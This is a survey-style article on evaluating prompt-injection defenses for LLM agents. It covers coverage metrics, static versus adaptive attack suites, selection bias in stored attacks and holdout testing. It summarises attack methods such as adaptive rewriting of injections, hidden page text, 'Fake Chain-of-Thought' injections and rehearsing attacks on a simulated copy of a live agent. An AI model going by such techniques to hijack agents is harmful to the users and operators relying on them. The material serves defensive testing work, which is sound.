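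| **Boundary** | Extreme values of tool parameters tried, out of all listed |
| **Model** | Models tested, out of those the agent should support |

A team can calculate the first four measures from records of each run, without seeing inside the model. The overall score is the geometric mean of all five, so it is zero if any measure is zero.

Path coverage has the hardest denominator, because nobody knows how many paths an agent could take. Bhardwaj estimates it with Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from a limited sample. If d is the number of distinct paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, then

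estimated total = d + f₁²/(2f₂).

Many paths seen only once suggest many paths not yet seen. If a suite produces 40 distinct paths, 12 of them seen once and 4 seen twice, the estimated total is 40 + 12²/(2 × 4) = 58, and path coverage is 40/58, or 69%.

If one more run takes a new path, the suite has 41 distinct paths, 13 of them seen once. The estimated total number of paths rises to about 62, so estimated coverage falls to 66% even though the suite explored more. Bhardwaj notes that such drops can happen. Ecologists also treat Chao1 as a lower limit on the number of species, so the true coverage may be less than 69%. The formula also assumes something like random sampling, but a team chooses its attacks deliberately.

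State coverage is 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of distinct situations the tests reach and λ is the number the team expects for that kind of agent. If λ is 50, reaching 50 situations gives 63% coverage and reaching 100 gives 86%. The result depends heavily on λ, which the team has to estimate from earlier test runs, a circularity Bhardwaj acknowledges.

These measures have another problem when the tests are attacks. The cooking site's assistant changes the shopping list during an attack only if the defense fails, so a weaker defense raises tool coverage and makes the suite look more thorough. To avoid this, the team can either count the tools its attacks target, whether or not the assistant uses them, or measure coverage with the defense off.

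Bhardwaj states as a proposition that a suite with higher coverage on all five measures will find at least as many faults on average, "under mild regularity conditions" that the paper does not specify. The experiments cited as support do not compare coverage with faults found. The link is plausible for tools, since a tool that no attack targets is untested, but so far it is only an assumption.

### Inside the model

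Researchers who test neural networks have a closer equivalent of line coverage, called neuron coverage. A network consists of units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Calculating it requires access to the model's internal values, which companies do not provide for models such as Claude or GPT.

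Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, examined whether such measures work on language models under jailbreak attacks. They ruled out many as impractical. Some require knowing every neuron's normal range over the full training data, and storing the internal values for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. They tested the remaining five criteria on four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters.

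One experiment measured coverage on 1,500 ordinary questions, then again after adding either 500 paraphrases of those questions or 500 jailbreak attacks. Under a good criterion, coverage should barely rise with the paraphrases and rise clearly with the attacks. Neuron coverage in the attention layers, which relate the words of a prompt to each other, rose by 3.2% with the paraphrases and 15.2% with the attacks. A related measure, which counts neurons that were among the ten most active for at least one input, rose by 7.5% and 17.4%, respectively.

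The criterion that counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons rose by 33.0% in both cases. Adding 500 queries to 1,500 is a 33.3% increase, so this criterion measured little more than the number of queries. Zhou and colleagues judged neuron coverage and the top-ten measure the most reliable of the five criteria.

They also tested whether coverage can guide a search for new attacks. Starting from five jailbreaks against Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 wrote ten rewordings in each round. One method continued from the rewording that raised coverage most, and the other picked one at random. Each method produced 250 attacks in total, and in the fifth round 32 attacks succeeded with coverage and 12 without. The other criteria lack this kind of evidence, in which both methods get the same number of attempts. However, it comes from one small experiment on one old model.

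There is another explanation for the difference between paraphrases and attacks. The attacks came from another dataset and used unusual templates, so neuron coverage may have responded to anything unlike the ordinary questions. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, provide evidence for this. They reversed the setup by starting with harmful requests and adding various kinds of prompts, including harmless ones. The table compares the average of the same five neuron criteria with the average of six new ones, on two benchmarks and three models of about 7 billion parameters:

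| Prompts added | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More harmful requests** | 8.8 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| **Paraphrases** | 7.8 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 6.7 |
| **Harmless requests** | 21.6 | 0.8 | 43.3 | 2.7 |
| **Successful jailbreaks** | 9.6 | 7.7 | 12.9 | 17.9 |

*Percentage increase in coverage over the starting suite.*

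Adding harmless requests raised the neuron coverage scores two to three times as much as adding successful jailbreaks did. The harmless requests stood out among harmful ones, just as the attacks had stood out among ordinary questions. A team that used neuron coverage to improve a suite of attacks could therefore raise its score by adding harmless requests, such as requests for recipes.

RACC avoids this by measuring only directions related to harm. It runs 100 harmful requests through the model, then uses principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize many numbers with a few, to find the 64 main directions in which the model's internal values vary. It then measures how far each test prompt moves the model along each direction. Three of its six criteria count single directions, such as the share that at least one test activates strongly. The other three count combinations, such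 as pairs of directions active in the same test.

The averages behave as intended, but not every criterion does. On ORBench, the criterion that counts each prompt's two strongest directions rose by 15.4% with paraphrases and 15.2% with new harmful requests, so it did not distinguish repetition from new content. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the starting suites already covered nearly every direction and every pair, so those two criteria could barely rise.

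RACC also helped with selecting attacks. Wei and colleagues took a pool in which 70% of the jailbreak attempts had failed and ranked small batches by how much coverage each would add. The first half of the batches contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average when ranked by RACC, compared with 89 when ranked by the neuron criteria. Both counts cover the same number of batches, so this is fairly good evidence that RACC has some connection to faults.

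For injection, RACC's main limit is that its directions represent harmful content. When Wei and colleagues tested categories of harm absent from the 100 calibration requests, coverage fell, as it should. A hidden request to add jam to a shopping list isn't harmful content, so RACC might not register it. A team would have to calibrate on injections instead, and nobody has shown that this works. If the team's application runs on a closed model, it could only measure coverage on an open substitute, whose internal directions may differ.

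### Thousands of copies of one attack

A suite can be large because it contains many different attacks or many versions of a few. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the difference matters, although its experiment concerns data for training a defense, not suites for testing one.

The researchers compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by trial and error to write injections that work. Both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained two copies of the model to resist injection, one on each attacker's injections, and tested both on 40 AgentDojo tasks using three attacks that neither copy had seen.

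PISmith's collection of injections was larger than RL-Hammer's but produced a weaker defense. Under the most successful of the three attacks, the ASR was 47.5% for the model trained on PISmith's injections and 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives the counts as 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. The researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the rates apply to known weak spots.

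The difference of 19 to 11 is suggestive at best, since a gap at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time by Fisher's exact test. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of the three other setups, which used another training method, another model or both. But those gaps were only one or two tasks out of 40, and the third setup reversed the order. On the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, the collections were almost the same size anyway, with 1,783 and 1,671 injections.

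The proposed explanation is that the attacks are redundant. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by repeating the trick on other tasks. Both tools have safeguards against repetition, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its safeguard by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

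*PIPETTE* measured how much attacks vary in strategy, not just wording, by having a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent. A program reduced these descriptions to a smaller set of basic strategies. Another model then rated how well the strategies found so far explained attacks from outside the collection, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine checks. A new attacker that earned an extra reward for unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.60.

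Models trained on the new attacker's injections were hijacked on at most 10% of the 40 tasks by attackers that kept revising their attempts. This result doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the training method changed too. The strategy score also has a narrow basis, since the outside attacks all came from one method, which imitates chat formatting, and language models produced both the descriptions and the ratings.

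It is still a practical criterion for an injection suite, because it requires only the text of the attacks. A team with a few hundred attacks could sort them by hand. Suppose the cooking site finds that its 300 attacks are 30 versions each of ten strategies, and that results for versions of the same strategy correlate at 0.5. The formula for repeated runs gives a divisor of 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 300 attacks provide about as much information as 19 unrelated ones. The team could drop many of the versions with little loss and use the saved runs to test strategies it doesn't have.

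## How well a passed suite predicts resistance to new attacks

A static suite tests a defense against attacks fixed in advance. However varied those attacks are, a pass is evidence only that the defense has not become noticeably worse against them. Whether it resists attackers more broadly also depends on attacks nobody has written yet, including those an attacker will write after seeing how the defense responds.

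A confidence interval accounts for chance in which attacks ended up in the suite, but it assumes that future attacks will come from the same mix. An adaptive attacker changes that mix, so the interval does not measure how well the defense will resist new attacks.

### A defense that held for 25 rounds

Every prompt-level defense eventually failed the adaptive test by Deep and colleagues. The test covered nine configurations of an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the model's safety filters turned off. One had no defense, six had a single defense each, one combined all six, and one combined all but the output filter. After each round of ten prompts, the attacker, built on the same model, used its five most successful prompts as material for the next round. A reply counted as a leak if it contained a secret, the assistant's name, or seven consecutive words of the system prompt.

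Over 25 rounds, the sandwich defense leaked in 0.4% of attempts, or one in 250, and that leak was only a fragment of the instructions. Over 277 rounds, it leaked in 3.8% of attempts, and the campaign ended with a reply that gave away secrets. (The paper calls these figures shares of rounds, but 0.4% is less than one round in 25, so they must be shares of attempts.)

One leak in 250 attacks gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.2%, which excludes the later leak rate. The interval was a fair estimate for attacks like the first 250, but the attacker then wrote better ones. There was also little warning, because for every defense that broke, the best score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to almost full disclosure in a single round.

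Only the two configurations with an output filter had no leaks. The combination without that filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attempts, but no reply scored high enough to count as containing a secret. So layers that each failed alone still limited the damage when combined. Most configurations went through only one long campaign, so the round at which each one broke could easily change in a repeat. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

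### Rewriting attacks against the live defense

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between static and adaptive attacks for ten defenses on five models. Its program starts from existing attacks on AgentDojo tasks. A language model takes the record of which attacks have worked, generates a possible reason the others failed, and writes a new one. The program places the new attack in the content the agent reads, counts how many user requests it hijacks, and repeats the process six times. The attacker receives only these counts, not the defense or the agent's reasoning.

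These are some of the results on GPT-4o-mini, over 389 combinations of user task and attacker goal:

| Defense | How it works | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| **Reminder** | Prompt text | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| **Delimiters** | Prompt text | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| **DataFilter** | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| **ProtectAI** | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
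| **PIGuard** | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| **CaMeL** | Restricts what the agent does | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard scored perfectly against the static attack, ahead of ProtectAI, but did worse than ProtectAI against the adaptive attack. PIGuard deletes sentences that read like instructions. In one successful attack, the new text looked like ordinary payment details on a bill, so the filter had nothing to delete. CaMeL checks where the values in a tool call came from, so rewording did not help the attacker. However, CaMeL also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.7% to 26.3%.

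The adaptive attack barely changed the results for the two prompt-level defenses, mainly because the static attack already beat them so often. In some rows of the table, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Ma and colleagues required every reported attack to be new, while a real attacker could keep whichever version worked best. They ran each test once and reported no confidence intervals, so the small differences in the table mean little.

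Russinovich ran the same kind of attack against gpt-oss-20b and let the attacker keep its starting texts. The results are more informative about prompt-level defenses:

| Defense | ASR, AgentDojo's stored attacks | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 48.3% | 67.3% |
| **Reminder** | 27.3% | 47.3% |
| **Sandwich** | 31.6% | 48.9% |
| **Delimiters** | 42.0% | 58.5% |
| **PromptGuard 2, a filter** | 20.5% | 52.7% |

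The reminder lowered the attack success rate by 21 points against the stored attacks and by 20 against the adaptive one, while the filter's reduction fell from 28 points to 15. Russinovich concludes that the prompt-level defenses collapsed, and nearly half or more of the adaptive attempts did succeed despite them. But the success rate also rose without any defense, by about as much as it did with the reminder.

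The two columns cover different sets of cases, so this comparison is approximate. If the comparison holds up, a static suite is better at estimating how much a warning helps than how often attackers will succeed. This may not be true for longer campaigns, since six rewrites are far fewer than the 277 rounds the sandwich defense survived in the Gemini test.

The user's request also matters. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user relied on the content for instructions. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, and in 17% where the user specified everything. The first figure comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared without a defense. In the invented cooking example, a suite in which users only ask for summaries would provide little evidence of how well the defense works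 when a user asks the assistant to buy whatever the recipe calls for.

### Real attacks and stronger attackers

Testing with attacks found in real use can also make an agent look safer than it is. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took injections from webpages that a deployed browser agent had read and from an earlier benchmark, then tried them on seven agents in 1,024 tasks. If the original text failed, other models revised it using feedback from the run, for up to 64 attempts in total.

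The original texts succeeded in 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. After revision, the range was 30.66 to 95.41%. The agents' ranking also changed. Claude Sonnet 5 was more vulnerable than GPT-5.5 to the original texts (2.05% compared with 0.49%) but much less vulnerable to the revised ones (30.66% compared with 65.23%). Kimi K2 had one of the lowest rates before revision (0.59%) and the highest after it.

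The revised attacks had more attempts, which accounts for some of the increase but can't account for all of it for GPT-5.5. At a success rate of 0.49% per attempt, 64 attempts without revision would succeed in at most about 27% of tasks. These figures measure the agents' own resistance, not the effect of a prompt-level defense.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against attackers with full knowledge of each defense and a large computing budget. The attacks used gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, searches guided by a language model, and human red-teamers. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of most of these defenses had found success rates near zero.

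Ma and colleagues argue that this shows which defenses can be broken in principle, while their own attacker, which uses fewer resources, is closer to what an ordinary outsider could do. When they gave their attacker more information, including PIGuard's internal scores, its attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, apparently because it focused on passing the filter and wrote attacks that directed the agent less effectively. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not test defenses like CaMeL that restrict an agent's actions, so its results do not apply to them.

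### The same defense on another benchmark

A defense can fail on new attacks even if nobody adapts them to it. Geng and colleagues ran eight published defenses on several benchmarks through one common program. None of the eight consists only of prompt text, but the comparison shows how much a result can depend on where the attacks come from:

| Defense | Open-Prompt-Injection | SEP | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
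|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 44% | 72% | 42% | 40% |
| **DataSentinel** | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| **PromptArmor** | 31% | 69% | 6% | 1% |
| **PISanitizer** | 4% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

*ASR. The first two benchmarks used Qwen3-4B and the last two GPT-4o.*

DataSentinel stopped every attack on Open-Prompt-Injection but almost none on AgentDyn. Some of the same researchers created both DataSentinel and Open-Prompt-Injection, which may explain the strong result there. PromptArmor showed the opposite pattern, although letting through only 1% of attacks on AgentDyn is less impressive given that the agent completed only 6% of its ordinary tasks there. The change of model may explain some of the differences between the left and right halves of the table, but not why DataSentinel let through none of the attacks on one Qwen benchmark and 29% on the other.

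PISanitizer did well on four benchmarks but did not help on a fifth, WASP, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 38% with it and 37% without it. It also failed against an adaptive attack, in which another model rewrote the injection in ten styles and kept refining it. The average ASR over 13 datasets rose from 4% with a fixed template to 86% with the adaptive attack. Part of that increase comes from extra attempts, because the template had one try while the adaptive attack could try repeatedly and stopped at its first success.

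Some attacks contain no instruction that a defense could recognize. Geng and colleagues planted false information to make the model answer a question wrongly, and the attack succeeded 81% of the time both without a defense and with PIGuard. A suite containing only planted commands would not reveal this weakness.

### Why stored attacks flatter a new model

Many suites grow by collecting attacks that worked. This creates a selection bias in favor of whatever comes next. Suppose someone tries 1,000 attacks on two models that are equally easy to attack:

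| | Beats the new model | Fails on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| **Beats the old model** | 30 | 70 |
| **Fails on the old model** | 70 | 830 |

Each model is vulnerable to 100 attacks. A team that has only used the old model will have collected the 100 attacks in the top row. When it switches, the ASR drops from 100% to 30%, and the new model looks much safer because the suite is missing the 70 attacks that beat only that model. A team switching in the other direction would see the same improvement.

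The bias also affects wording changes. If the suite consists of attacks that got past the old warning, a new warning of the same quality will tend to look better than the old one, because the suite leaves out attacks that only the old wording stopped.

Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose each of the 1,000 attacks has a 10% chance of succeeding on any run. One run will produce about 100 successes, but if the team reruns those 100 on the same model, only about ten will succeed again. The ASR falls from 100% to about 10% although nothing has changed. The old version's result therefore has to come from a fresh run, not the run used to select the attacks. This removes the chance effect but not the bias in the table.

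The LLMail-Inject email contest, which ran its assistant on more than one model, gives an idea of the size of the bias. Russinovich calculated that attacks that had beaten one model worked 14.3% of the time (44 of 307) when participants resubmitted them against another. Even if the two models were equally easy to attack, a team that collected successful attacks on one and ran them on the other would see the ASR fall from 100% to about 14%. Participants chose which attacks to resubmit, so the rate for all successful attacks could be higher or lower.

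The contest's successful attacks worked even less often when replayed on gpt-oss-20b, succeeding in 128 of 2,052 replays (6.2%). AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time on the same model, so the contest replays alone would make it look too resistant. The two warnings in the contest assistant's prompt explain only part of the difference between the two rates, since most of the contest attacks in Russinovich's sample failed even without the warnings.

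CounterSteer, Russinovich's own defense, stopped all 2,052 replays. The adaptive attacker still succeeded 17.5% of the time on the same model, compared with 67.3% without the defense. A team that had seen only the replay results would have expected a rate close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar drop when they moved successful attacks to a different harness.

### Two ways to reduce the bias

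A team can keep only attacks that work on several models, as Gray Swan did for its benchmark. The models used to select the attacks should not include either of the two versions under test, so that neither has an advantage.

Keeping only the attacks that also beat a second model removes most of them. At the contest's transfer rate, about 143 of every 1,000 attacks that beat one model would remain. The team also has to pay for runs on models it doesn't use, and it loses attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to its own model, which may be the ones a determined attacker would find.

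There is some indirect evidence that models share weaknesses. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers eventually succeeded against all seven agents in 284 of the 1,024 tasks. But Chen and colleagues revised the attacks separately for each agent, so this doesn't show that the same text would have worked on all of them.

The other remedy is to search for new attacks against each version. The attacker must use the same model snapshot, starting texts and number of attempts for both, or a stronger attacker could make the defense look weaker. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had this problem.

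This is the more direct remedy, but it costs more. Suppose the cooking site picks 30 attacker goals, allows six rewrites for each, and tries every rewrite on ten user requests. That takes 1,800 runs per version, or 3,600 to compare two versions. At $5 per run, the comparison would cost $18,000, not counting the model that writes the attacks. Running 300 stored attacks once on both versions would cost $3,000.

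It is unclear how large a search needs to be. Against PIGuard, Ma and colleagues got an attack success rate of 26.0% with two iterations, 28.0% with six and 30.8% with twelve, so even a small search found most of what a larger one did. In the Gemini test, by contrast, a search that stopped at 25 rounds would have missed every disclosure of secrets under the sandwich defense. Results also vary between searches because the attacker is a language model. Since the two versions face different attacks, the team also loses the statistical advantage of paired comparisons.

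A team can get some evidence of whether a new version is more resistant by running the attacks found on the old version against the new one, and the reverse. If 30% of each set works on the other version, neither looks stronger. If nearly all of the attacks found on the new version work on the old one, but few of those found on the old version work on the new one, that suggests a real improvement. This takes only one extra set of runs per version.

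### When the suite stops producing failures

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 97% on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks for indirect injection. Like the older benchmark that Anthropic stopped reporting, these tests no longer distinguish between strong models.

OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, by having it play against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, while the defenders earned one for resisting and completing their tasks. OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios that were not part of its training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. A suite built from the human attacks would therefore have missed weaknesses in at least 71% of the scenarios.

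An early version of GPT-Red also found a class of direct injection that OpenAI describes as new and calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. No suite written before their discovery would have contained them, so GPT-5.1 could have passed every stored test and still been vulnerable to them.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attacks on a simulated copy, then used them on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included canceling another customer's order. Attackers who can build a close copy of an application can search for working attacks without the operator noticing the failed attempts.

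OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This rate calls for caution because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train the model, although the test scenarios were new. Sol's 20.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark doesn't contradict the lower rate, since that benchmark tests indirect injection and allows 15 attempts, but it does suggest that other attackers may do far better than GPT-Red.

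When a team edits its warning until every stored attack fails, passing the suite mostly reflects how closely the warning was fitted to those attacks, rather than how well it would resist new ones.

### Why static suites are still worth running

A static suite is still useful because it is inexpensive to run and anyone can repeat the same attacks a month later. It also lets a team compare two versions attack by attack. An adaptive test changes its attacks on each run, so a difference between two results may come from the search for attacks rather than from a difference between the versions.

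A failure is more informative than a pass. If a stored attack works, a real attacker could use it unchanged. The static attack success rate is therefore a minimum for what a capable attacker could achieve against the same tasks, apart from chance variation and scoring errors. A rise after an update means that this minimum has risen. The evidence is stronger if the attacks were developed against the old version, because that selection favors a lower rate on the new one. A fall, or a rate of zero, does not show how much better a new attack would do.

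Static attacks can find problems that an adaptive search misses. When Gemini-2.5-Flash was given the reminder, AgentDojo's static attack succeeded in 45.0% of cases and AutoDojo's new attacks in 29.6%. A team that replaced its static attacks with that search would have underestimated how vulnerable the model was.

Not all attackers adapt to a particular application. Someone who plants text on a public webpage may be targeting any agent that reads it. For that threat, replaying real injections unchanged is a reasonable test, and the rates of 0.49 to 4.00% in *BrowseSafe++* may be closer to today's risk than the rates after 64 attempts. However, Chen and colleagues found these injections among pages that a classifier or a list of suspicious patterns had flagged, so subtler attacks may be missing.

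### Holding out families, sources and dates

A team can measure how well its defense generalizes by reserving some attacks, writing and adjusting the warning using the rest, and then running the reserved attacks once. How the attacks are divided matters because a random split puts near-copies of the same attack in both groups, and the test then measures little more than how well the warning handles attacks it was adjusted for.

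Even a careful split between development and test attacks can leave near-duplicates in both sets. Russinovich separated attacks by template, but later found that 12 of 52 test cases differed from a development template only in capitalization or a single space. The duplicates made no visible difference to the results. Converting both sets to lowercase and removing extra spaces before comparing them would have caught these cases.

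Holding out whole families is a stricter test. A family is a group of attacks that share a strategy, such as impersonating an administrator. Suppose the cooking site has 30 attacks in each of ten families. It uses seven families while revising its warning and reserves three:

| | No defense | Revised warning | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven families used for revision** | 67 of 210 | 4 of 210 | 94% |
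| **Three reserved families** | 27 of 90 | 11 of 90 | 59% |

The two groups of attacks were about equally strong without a defense, so the warning generalizes only partly. The team should also look at each attack family separately, because if ten of the 11 successes came from one family, the warning has a gap specific to that family.

The ninety attacks come from only three families, so the sample size for this purpose is three. If the warning had stopped all three, and they were a random sample of the families that attackers use, up to 63% of families could get past it (1 − 0.05^(1/3), at 95% confidence). With ten reserved families, the limit would be 26%. Adding families therefore improves the estimate more than adding versions of each, which are often redundant.

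Holding out a source means reserving all attacks from one contest, research group or automated attacker for testing. Geng and colleagues did something close to this when they moved defenses between benchmarks. It tests for patterns of style and scoring that attacks from one source may share, and it would have revealed DataSentinel's dependence on Open-Prompt-Injection.

Holding out attacks by date is the closest test of whether today's defense will stop next month's attacks. The team freezes the warning on a set date and tests it only on attacks that first appeared afterwards. *BrowseSafe++* records when each injection appeared on a live page over about a year, so a team could split it this way. The cutoff should fall after the end of the model's training data. Otherwise the model may have learned to resist those particular attacks during training, and the team would mistake old attacks for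 new ones.

A reserved set of attacks loses its value once the team starts fixing the failures it reveals. Russinovich allowed only one run per test set, with the settings fixed beforehand. An alternative version of CounterSteer won every comparison during development but lost on the reserved attacks, so Russinovich rejected it.

A defense that does well on reserved attacks can still fail against an attacker who adapts. On gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded against CounterSteer at most 13.5% of the time on each of its reserved test sets. A search over 24 wordings of attacks that alter one detail of a legitimate action, such as an email's recipient, then found at least one that worked in 13 of 18 cases. Some of the most successful wordings were mild corrections that claimed no authority.

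## How teams build, run and renew their suites

Few open-source agent projects test for prompt injection. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 such projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. They found conventional software tests in 137 and security or safety tests in 95. Only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks.

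Even that may overstate how many could detect a weakened defense, because Dai and colleagues recorded whether a test existed, not whether it worked. One project they describe tests that its program puts a fixed header at the start of a prompt and rejects file paths containing line breaks. These tests cover ordinary code, so they would give the same result whatever model read the prompt. On the other hand, some companies may publish their code but keep their attacks private.

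In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined what tests cover in 39 frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable parts such as tools and workflows, while prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. The study covers unit tests, which check small pieces of code, so it could have missed separate attack suites. Hasan and colleagues urge application developers to adopt regression testing for prompts.

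### How often prompts change

Developers edit prompts regularly, often in ways that look harmless. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) collected 1,262 edited prompts from 243 GitHub repositories, up to August 2024. They counted 1,463 changes, since some edits made more than one. More than half of these changes added something or altered the meaning, but 32% were rewordings, reorderings, formatting changes, or spelling or grammar corrections, which a developer would not expect to affect security.

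The edits are also hard to trace. Only 21.9% of the commits (saved sets of changes) mentioned the prompt in their description, usually with a general phrase such as "Update prompts". When Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to run the old and new prompts from 101 projects that had documented a change, they found usable test cases or example inputs in only seven. Their data come from Python projects and are more than two years old.

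The more recent *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analyzes 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Most of the prompts are leaked or reconstructed, so their histories are unreliable, but Anthropic publishes dated versions of some of its own. From one release to the next, an average of 1,319 words changed in the Sonnet prompts and 1,424 in the Opus prompts, counting additions and deletions, so a replaced word counts twice. These are still substantial revisions, since five recent versions average about 3,080 words.

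Defense text makes up very little of these documents. A keyword classifier labeled 0.2% of the words in the collection as explicit boundaries against injection, but this figure is rough because the classifier was right on only 35 of 48 sample passages. In a sample covering all 62 vendors, 35 had at least one technique that Patsakis and colleagues count as an injection defense. Most of those only told the model not to reveal its prompt, which would not stop an injection from adding jam to the invented cooking site's shopping list.

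### Changing models after the deadline

For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for commits that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date. Developers had usually written the model's name directly into the source code, and 94% of migrations involved editing that code. By keyword count, 8% of the commits changed a prompt and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. By another count, 11% added a line of code that looked like a check, so the 4.5% may be too low.

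A late commit doesn't always mean the application broke. People who read a sample of the late migrations judged 40% to be repairs and 45% to be planned changes with no breakage mentioned. The search may also have overrepresented late repairs, because its terms included the error message "model_not_found". A team that tested a replacement early and never named the old model in its commit would not appear in the data.

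Developers given longer notice tended to migrate earlier. An estimated 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's, which had longer notice periods. But across the 13 retirements analyzed, the correlation fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Kim notes that the retirement with the longest notice, a year, required developers to rewrite their code, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead.

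A team that migrates late can no longer run its injection suite on the old model, so it can't make the four-cell comparison. It has only its saved results for that model, and these may predate other changes to the application.

In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, the old application had hidden from users that its model was no longer available, for example by showing an apology instead of an answer. One dog-breed identifier returned "Golden Retriever" for every photo. A suite run against such an application would report a perfect ASR of zero because the attacks would never reach a model.

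### What pinning protects against

A team that pins its model by requesting a named snapshot can rule out a model change. If the ASR rises, the team can first check its own changes to the prompt, tools or documents, although the provider's infrastructure may also have changed. Pinning doesn't stop attackers from finding new attacks.

The protection ends on the retirement date, and switching to an undated name doesn't extend it. A developer asked in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, whether the name gpt-5-mini would still work after its dated snapshot was retired and whether moving to it was a safe way to migrate. OpenAI now lists both names for shutdown on December 11, 2026. Anthropic likewise retires the dated and undated names of Claude Opus 4.5 on the same day, January 22, 2027.

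Teams should not count on the longest notice period in a provider's policy. OpenAI's policy sets a six-month minimum for generally available models, but on October 14, 2026 the company announced that its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. *AEGIS* used an automated process to optimize its defense prompt for one of them, GPT-4.1-mini. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the experiment on that model through the standard API.

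The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. A reply in the forum thread quoted a table that recommended GPT-5.5 for users of the GPT-5 snapshot. By November 2026, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that had tested GPT-5.5 early would need to run its suite again if it followed the newer advice.

Teams can automate the reminder. OpenAI's model list has an optional shutdown-date field that a program can read. Anthropic publishes the earliest possible retirement date of each active model, such as September 22, 2027 for Opus 5.5, and lets customers export their usage by model. Kim proposes a check that makes the software build fail before a model used in the code expires. For a defense, teams need the reminder early enough to run the four-cell comparison and fix any problems it reveals.

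### Where the attacks come from

The most complete proposal for running a suite comes from regulated software, where a team may have to show an auditor how it tested each release. Zhou (2026) based the framework in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* on earlier research and on work with an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. The framework covers factual errors, privacy and bias as well as adversarial attacks. Zhou has not tested it across several organizations, so the paper documents a plan without showing that it works.

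In this framework, testers or automated attackers first explore the application for weaknesses, and the team then adds some of the successful attacks to the suite as repeatable test cases. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang recommends doing the same with real incidents. Zang is an engineer at Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool, and the article is a vendor's advice, not a study of what teams do.

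Suppose hidden text in a real page gets jam added to a cooking site user's list. To turn the incident into a test case, the team replaces the user's details with invented ones but keeps the position and format of the hidden text, since both can affect whether the attack works. It then runs the case several times on the version that failed. If the attack never succeeds there, the copy is missing something the attack needed and can't show whether a fix works.

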